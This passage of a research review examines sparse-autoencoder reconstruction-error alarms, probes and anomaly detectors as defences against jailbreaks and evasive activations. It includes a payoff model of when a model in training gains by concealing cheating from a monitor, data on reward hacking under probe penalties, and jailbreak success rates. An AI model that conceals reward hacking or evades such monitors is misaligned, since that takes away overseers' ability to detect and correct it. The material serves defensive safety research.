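The results for language models are more encouraging. Fel and colleagues found that newly fitted linear probes recovered the concept in most settings. The original probe also stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward, without passing gradients through the score. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports a similar outcome with a probe that read a frozen copy of the model. Learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model being trained than evading the probe, though the researchers say further optimization might change this.

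*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models backdoor defense as a game. The attacker chooses a function and then receives a random input, the trigger. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which.

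A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. With realistic computing power, whether the defender wins depends on the kind of function. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can use any reasonably small circuit can hide the change from every efficient defender.

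For small decision trees, by contrast, the defender can check how deep in the tree an input ends up, because triggers tend to end up unusually deep. This resembles an anomaly alarm, since it tests for an unusual computation. But Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, where this kind of check fails. An altered logical formula gives the wrong answer on just one input, yet on random data every gate receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so checking each gate for improbable patterns would find nothing. An SAE applied to one layer at a time could miss an abnormal computation in the same way.

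The game is only an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly later. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, and developers can inspect the training process, which the defender in the game can't do. But the attacker in the game must use a randomly chosen trigger, and a real model doesn't have that limit.

### Whether a cost to the attacker is protection

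Even if an attacker can evade an alarm, they may have to accept a worse answer from the model or search longer for a prompt that works. The alarm's value depends on how these drawbacks compare with what the attacker gains.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works this out for a model that can cheat on its training tasks. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1, which the developer withholds if a monitor detects it. Overt cheating costs $k$ and has a detection probability of $d_O$. Concealed cheating costs an extra $c$ and has a lower detection probability, $d_K$. Their expected payoffs are

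$$u_O = 1 - d_O - k, \qquad u_K = 1 - d_K - c - k$$

Concealed cheating therefore yields more reward than overt cheating whenever $d_O - d_K > c$. On a task the model can't solve honestly, where giving up yields no reward, concealed cheating is worse than giving up only when $d_K + c + k > 1$.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, with $k = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$. Overt cheating yields a net reward of 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.65, so training favours concealment. If an SAE alarm raised $c$, the reward lost to concealment, to 0.4, concealed cheating would still yield 0.35, and the model would learn it on tasks it couldn't solve. To prevent this by raising $c$ alone, the alarm would have to push it above 0.7. The model would then cheat overtly instead, which the monitor usually catches.

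But the larger reduction in reward from concealment would still help on other tasks. Suppose honest work on a solvable task yields a reward of 0.8 after subtracting effort, and the model assigns a probability $w$ to the task being unsolvable. Honest work then yields $0.8(1-w)$ on average. With the smaller reduction, the model does better by cheating whenever $w$ exceeds about 19%. With the larger one, it cheats only when $w$ exceeds about 56%. A moderate reduction can therefore make concealment much rarer without eliminating it.

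Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier study of evasion, in which coding models received penalties from deception probes. He measured how much more often each model passed the tests it could see than the full set, which included hidden tests. This gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a probe penalty, 46 of 86 with the smallest penalty and 13 of 90 with the largest. Gaps this large were therefore less common under stronger penalties.

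The same data show why a low probe score isn't enough. Of the 119 runs with low scores after training, 75 had gaps of more than 10 points. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model flagged 52 of the 119, but 33 of the remaining 67 still had gaps that large. In all 33, training had put little or no pressure on the model to stay close to its original behaviour. This suggests that penalizing movement away from the original model can help, although Hochberg's thresholds were illustrative and the data can't establish a failure rate for real systems.

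If each failed attempt risks an account that is hard to replace, even a modest increase in the number of attempts needed could deter many outside attackers. But an attacker who finds a working prompt can publish it, and others can then use it without searching for their own. Automated tools can also reduce the effort of searching over time, while the operator still has to review false alarms.

A loss of quality is harder to avoid, because it affects every use of the attack. If staying inside the acceptance region left the model unable to produce correct instructions for a dangerous procedure, the alarm would still be valuable. A small drop in accuracy would matter much less, especially if the attacker could ask several times and check the answers. A defender would need to measure this loss on harmful tasks, since evasion might spoil a long calculation but leave a short set of instructions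 usable.

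## Measures that could strengthen the signal

An attack evades an error alarm when its activations fall within the range the alarm accepts as normal. A defender could narrow that range by adding more dictionaries or another kind of model of normal activations. The defender could also prevent the unreconstructed part of an activation from affecting the model, or retrain the dictionary on a wider range of data. Researchers have tested parts of these ideas, but mostly for purposes other than catching evasive activations.

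### Several dictionaries, or a secret one

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures this difference between two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on part of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with different random seeds. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs.

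A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same counterpart in another SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and the share fell to 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the others.

These differences could help a defender who runs several SAEs at once, because an attack would have to get past all of them. In the earlier example, two encoders fit the training data equally well, but one reconstructed the abnormal activation (3, 3) perfectly and the other returned (0, 0), a squared error of 18. A defender who ran both and used the higher error would catch the attack without knowing in advance which encoder would detect it better.

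Averaging the reconstructions would weaken this signal. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses such an average to make reconstructions more accurate. For $J$ SAEs with reconstructions $\hat{x}_j$ and average reconstruction $\bar{x}$,

$$\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|\hat{x}_j - \bar{x}\|_2^2$$

The last term measures how much the SAEs disagree. In the example, the two SAEs have a mean squared error of 9, but their average reconstruction, (1.5, 1.5), has a squared error of only 4.5, because their disagreement accounts for the other 4.5. An alarm should therefore use the highest error or the disagreement itself.

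It is unclear whether real SAEs disagree enough on attacks for an ensemble to help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction. The unstable latents contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Some of them describe the same small subspace using different directions, so two SAEs can share few latents and still reconstruct much the same activations. SAEs of different sizes also tend to make their largest errors on the same tokens, so an ensemble may be much less varied than its latents suggest.

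When SAEs make similar errors on ordinary text, adding more of them to an ensemble adds few false alarms. If five SAEs each flagged 1% of clean prompts independently, 4.9% of clean prompts would trigger at least one alarm. If they all flagged the same prompts, the figure would stay at 1%. An ensemble is therefore most useful if its SAEs agree on ordinary text and disagree on attacks, but nothing in their training ensures this.

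A defender could also keep the SAE secret. This would stop an attacker from checking prompts against it, but an attacker with access to the model's activations could train a substitute and optimize against that. Gerasimov and colleagues' findings suggest that a prompt with low error on the substitute would often have low error on the secret SAE too. Scores based on rare latents might transfer less well, since those latents are more likely to differ between seeds. If the model's weights are also secret, training a substitute is much harder, so keeping the SAE secret gives more protection.

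Using a private selection of public SAEs provides less protection. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the *Gemma Scope* collection started from the same random seed, so a selection of them may vary less than SAEs from separate training runs.

To test an ensemble or a secret dictionary fairly, researchers could train ten SAEs with different seeds, let an attacker optimize against three of them, and measure how often the attack also passes the other seven. If it usually does, secrecy adds little. The test should also count how many refused requests an attacker needs to find a prompt that works, since an attacker can learn something about even a secret detector from its refusals.

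### A generative model of activations

A model of how normal activations are distributed could flag unfamiliar combinations of latents that an SAE reconstructs well.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models for this kind of distribution. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it can generate new samples by starting from pure noise. Theirs trained on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. During training, they mixed each activation $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

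$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The model receives $z_t$ and $t$ and has to predict $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the activation to the noise. From this prediction one can work out the model's estimate of the original activation.

To compare generated activations with real ones, they used the Fréchet distance. This summarizes each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and, in its usual form, computes

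$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one coordinate, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If both sets have a mean of 0 and their standard deviations are 10 and 9, the distance is 1.

| Activations compared with real ones | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
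|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Diffusion model samples | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The diffusion model did better than the SAE on both Llama 1B and Llama 8B, even though it started from noise while the SAE reconstructed real activations. Its advantage was much smaller on Llama 8B, where its distance above the floor was about 77% of the SAE's, compared with 18% on Llama 1B. The diffusion model for Llama 8B had only 6 layers, while the best one for Llama 1B had 24, so a deeper one might do better on Llama 8B.

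A low Fréchet distance doesn't show that a model can detect anomalies. Suppose real activations have one coordinate, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a Fréchet distance of zero from them, but its density is highest at 0, a value that never occurs in the real activations.

Luo and colleagues used their model for steering and probing. They mention as future work that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, but there appears to be no published test of their model as a detector. Such a detector could add noise to an activation, have the model estimate the original, and measure the error. For the abnormal activation (3, 3), an ideal model trained only on (3, 0) and (0, 3) would estimate a weighted average of those two. The squared error would then be at least 4.5, even though one of the encoders above reconstructs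 the activation perfectly.

The closest test of this idea had less promising results. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) trained a small diffusion model on activations from Qwen3 language models, averaged over each text. They scored each new text by how the estimated density changed around its activations, and compared this score with the Mahalanobis distance. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the diffusion score had an AUROC of 0.900 for detecting unfamiliar kinds of user requests, compared with 0.903 for the Mahalanobis distance. For detecting text from a different source, the figures were 0.949 and 0.951.

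With the smallest Qwen3, the diffusion score tied with the Mahalanobis distance on unfamiliar requests but did much worse on text from a different source (0.764 against 0.939). A defender should therefore try the Mahalanobis distance before training a diffusion model. However, averaging over the whole text may hide unusual tokens that a model like Luo and colleagues' could detect.

One theoretical argument for using density assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that ranking inputs by their density under the normal data gives the best possible AUROC if anomalies are spread uniformly over the space. This is because the best score is the ratio of the anomalies' density to the normal density, and a constant anomaly density doesn't affect the ranking. An adversary who can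 choose activations would concentrate them where the normal density is high. Le Lan and Dinh's objection also applies, because anomalies that are uniform in one set of coordinates won't generally be uniform in another.

Generative models can also seriously misjudge unfamiliar data. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that speech models sometimes assigned high likelihood to off-distribution samples. This warning is relevant because their models belong to the same broad family as Luo and colleagues'.

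*SurvAD* (2026) describes image anomalies that survive a diffusion model's reconstruction, so comparing the input with the output doesn't reveal them. It adds a small network that examines both images and can raise the anomaly score by any amount but lower it only slightly. A similar limit on lowering the score might be useful for an SAE alarm, because an attacker who fooled the extra network could do little to cancel a high reconstruction error. The network in *SurvAD* learns from anomalous examples, though, so it may not recognize new kinds of attack.

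Compute is another problem. The best diffusion model for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than Llama 1B itself, while the SAE has about 0.1 billion. Scoring every token this way could take more compute than generating it. The detector in Barkley and colleagues' test needs far less, with about 8 million parameters and a run time of 5.4 milliseconds per text.

A fair test would compare the SAE alarm alone, the SAE with the Mahalanobis distance, and the SAE with the diffusion score, all at the same false positive rate. The attacker should optimize against each of the three separately. If the diffusion score only helps against attacks that weren't optimized against it, the option that needs less compute is better.

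### Passing on only the reconstruction

A defender can replace every token's activation at a layer with its SAE reconstruction while the model is running. Later layers then never receive the error vector, so nothing in it can affect the output.

Passing the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers in place of the original activations makes the dictionary causally complete at that layer, which a second monitor on the latents needs. It also makes the latents harder to manipulate independently of the model. Li and colleagues changed an SAE's latents while barely changing the model's activations, but with this substitution, a change in the latents that alters the reconstruction also alters what the later layers receive. An attacker could still look for different latents that produce nearly the same reconstruction, or use familiar latents to support the harmful behaviour.

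In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested whether the replacement makes jailbreaks harder. They put a published SAE into one middle layer of each of six models. They used an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request, and optimized the attack for either the unmodified model or the model with the SAE. The attacker had full access in both cases. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

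| Model | Unmodified model, direct attack | With SAE, plain request | With SAE, attack made for unmodified model | With SAE, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

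On average, direct attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time against the unmodified models and 23.2% against the models with SAEs. This result is better evidence than most because the attacker could optimize through the SAE.

The results for the two Llama models suggest that the direct attack could have been stronger. On Llama 3.1 8B with the SAE, it succeeded less often than a plain request. On the 70B model, it did worse than an attack made for the unmodified model. An attacker who tried all three methods and used the best one for each model would succeed about 27% of the time on average, still less than half the figure for the unmodified models. The true figure could be higher, since attacks optimized against the SAE models improved substantially when Saiyed and colleagues let the search run longer.

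Adding SAEs also reduced the reported success rate of a second automated attack from 20.4% to 9.8%. However, plain harmful requests succeeded 30.9% of the time on the unmodified models, more often than the attack did, so this result provides little evidence about the defence. For a collection of ready-made jailbreak prompts, the effect depended on which classifier judged the answers. With one classifier, the average success rate was 23.2% without SAEs and 16.0% with them. With another, it was 44.8% and 41.4%.

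Stronger compression gave more protection. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks made for the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that used about 11 latents, and 21.2% with one that used about 310. The layer also mattered, with attacks succeeding 0.9% of the time when the SAE was at layer 5 and 51.4% when it was at layer 35. An SAE with only about 11 active latents presumably also discards much of what the model needs for ordinary work.

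The study's main gap is that it didn't measure the models' ordinary abilities. Its "utility" measure is the models' response to plain harmful requests. A model that produced only nonsense would look very robust by this measure. The SAE also increased Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with plain harmful requests, from 18.8% to 26.1%, so removing the error can weaken a model's refusals.

Other work gives some idea of how much replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harms performance. When Luo and colleagues did this at one layer of Llama 8B, the model's loss rose by 0.198, or by 0.222 for the instruction-tuned version. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, an increase of 0.198 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 18%. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports only a slight drop in a vision-language model's accuracy on questions about images when SAE reconstructions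 replaced all the image activations. This is a milder intervention than replacing everything, because the model still processed the question normally.

A single SAE also controls only one layer. Later layers can compute new activations that SAEs for those layers would miss, so the defender may want to replace activations with reconstructions at several layers. The reconstruction errors then accumulate. *ReSAE* (2026) reduces this problem by first removing the part of each layer's activations that a linear map can predict. Its SAEs explain less of the variance, but using them at several layers at once degrades the model's predictions less. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error may therefore be a poor choice for this defence.

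Training a model with such a bottleneck from the start might carry a smaller penalty than adding one afterwards. The models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) route predictions through a built-in module of concepts, with a residual for whatever the concepts miss. In their scaling experiments, the researchers dropped this residual 30% of the time during training. They found that the module imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. The models still have a residual, so this doesn't measure the penalty for removing it completely.

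A fair test would report both attack success and performance on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding and long documents. It should also include a control that adds random noise about as large as the SAE's error. If the noise reduces jailbreaks just as much for the same loss of ability, the benefit comes from disrupting the attack, not from the SAE's dictionary.

### Retraining on wider or adversarial data

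Adding unfamiliar but harmless text to the SAE's training data should reduce the error on such text and let the operator lower the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 400 because legal tables have a squared error of 400, and an attack has an error of 250. If retraining reduces the tables' error to 200, and no other harmless text scores higher, the operator can lower the threshold to 200 and catch the attack, provided the attack's error stays above 200. If the attack uses some of the same directions as the tables, its error will probably fall too.

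Training the SAE on attacks as well would teach it to reconstruct them, making reconstruction error less sensitive to them. The latent statistics could become less sensitive too. An SAE trained on the misspelt stories from *At the Edge of Understanding* would presumably learn latents for common typos, so those typos would no longer make the latent statistics look unusual.

In return, the dictionary may gain latents that respond to attacks, and a monitor can read those latents. The defender should still estimate firing rates from clean data alone. A latent that fires on 1 clean token in 100,000 contributes 16.6 bits to the earlier score $R(x)$. If the sample used to estimate firing rates includes enough attacks to make the latent fire on 1 token in 1,000, it contributes about 10 bits.

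One way to keep both benefits is to leave the old SAE in place and train a second one on the wider data. The defender can then score each activation by how much the second SAE improves on the first:

$$\|x - \hat{x}_{\text{old}}\|_2^2 - \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{new}}\|_2^2$$

Suppose an attack's reconstruction error is 300 under the first SAE and 120 under a second SAE whose training data include similar attacks, while a legal table's error is 400 under the first and 390 under the second. If the score is the drop in error, the attack scores 180 and the table scores 10, although the table has the higher error under both SAEs. This method resembles Le Lan and Dinh's suggestion to compare two densities, and shares its weakness of mainly detecting anomalies like those the defender chose.

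Another option is to change the training objective. Järve and colleagues mention outlier exposure, a method that gives a detector examples of plausible anomalies during training. For an SAE, the defender could add a penalty whenever the error on a known attack $a$ falls below some target $M$:

$$\max\left(0,\ M - \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2\right)$$

The SAE could be trained to reconstruct known attacks badly, which ordinary training doesn't encourage. This could also make the dictionary worse for interpretation, and it might raise the error on harmless activations that resemble the attacks. A defender could then find new attacks against the retrained SAE and train on those too, but success against attacks from earlier rounds wouldn't show that the next search will fail.

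To test retraining fairly, researchers should keep whole families of attacks out of the training data, not just individual prompts. They should then let an attacker optimize against the final SAE, and compare that SAE's detection rate with the old one's at the same false positive rate. They should report results for the error alarm and the latent monitor separately, because retraining may improve one and worsen the other.

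### Measuring success against an adaptive adversary

For all these measures, an attack should count as successful only if the model gives a useful harmful answer without triggering either the monitor or the alarm. The attacker should know everything about the defence except what the defender could realistically keep secret, and should have enough time that searching longer would not help much. Researchers should also try simple attacks and attacks made for other models, since the optimized attack on Llama did worse than both in some cases.

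The harmless test data should include difficult cases. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a different activation-based detector, which learns how benign prompts move through a model's layers and flags prompts that follow unusual paths. The paper tests defences on harmless prompts that look malicious, as well as on attacks adapted to the detector. Tests of an SAE alarm should also include long documents, rare languages and specialist subjects.

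The number of test requests also matters. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 failures, it could still be as high as about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.
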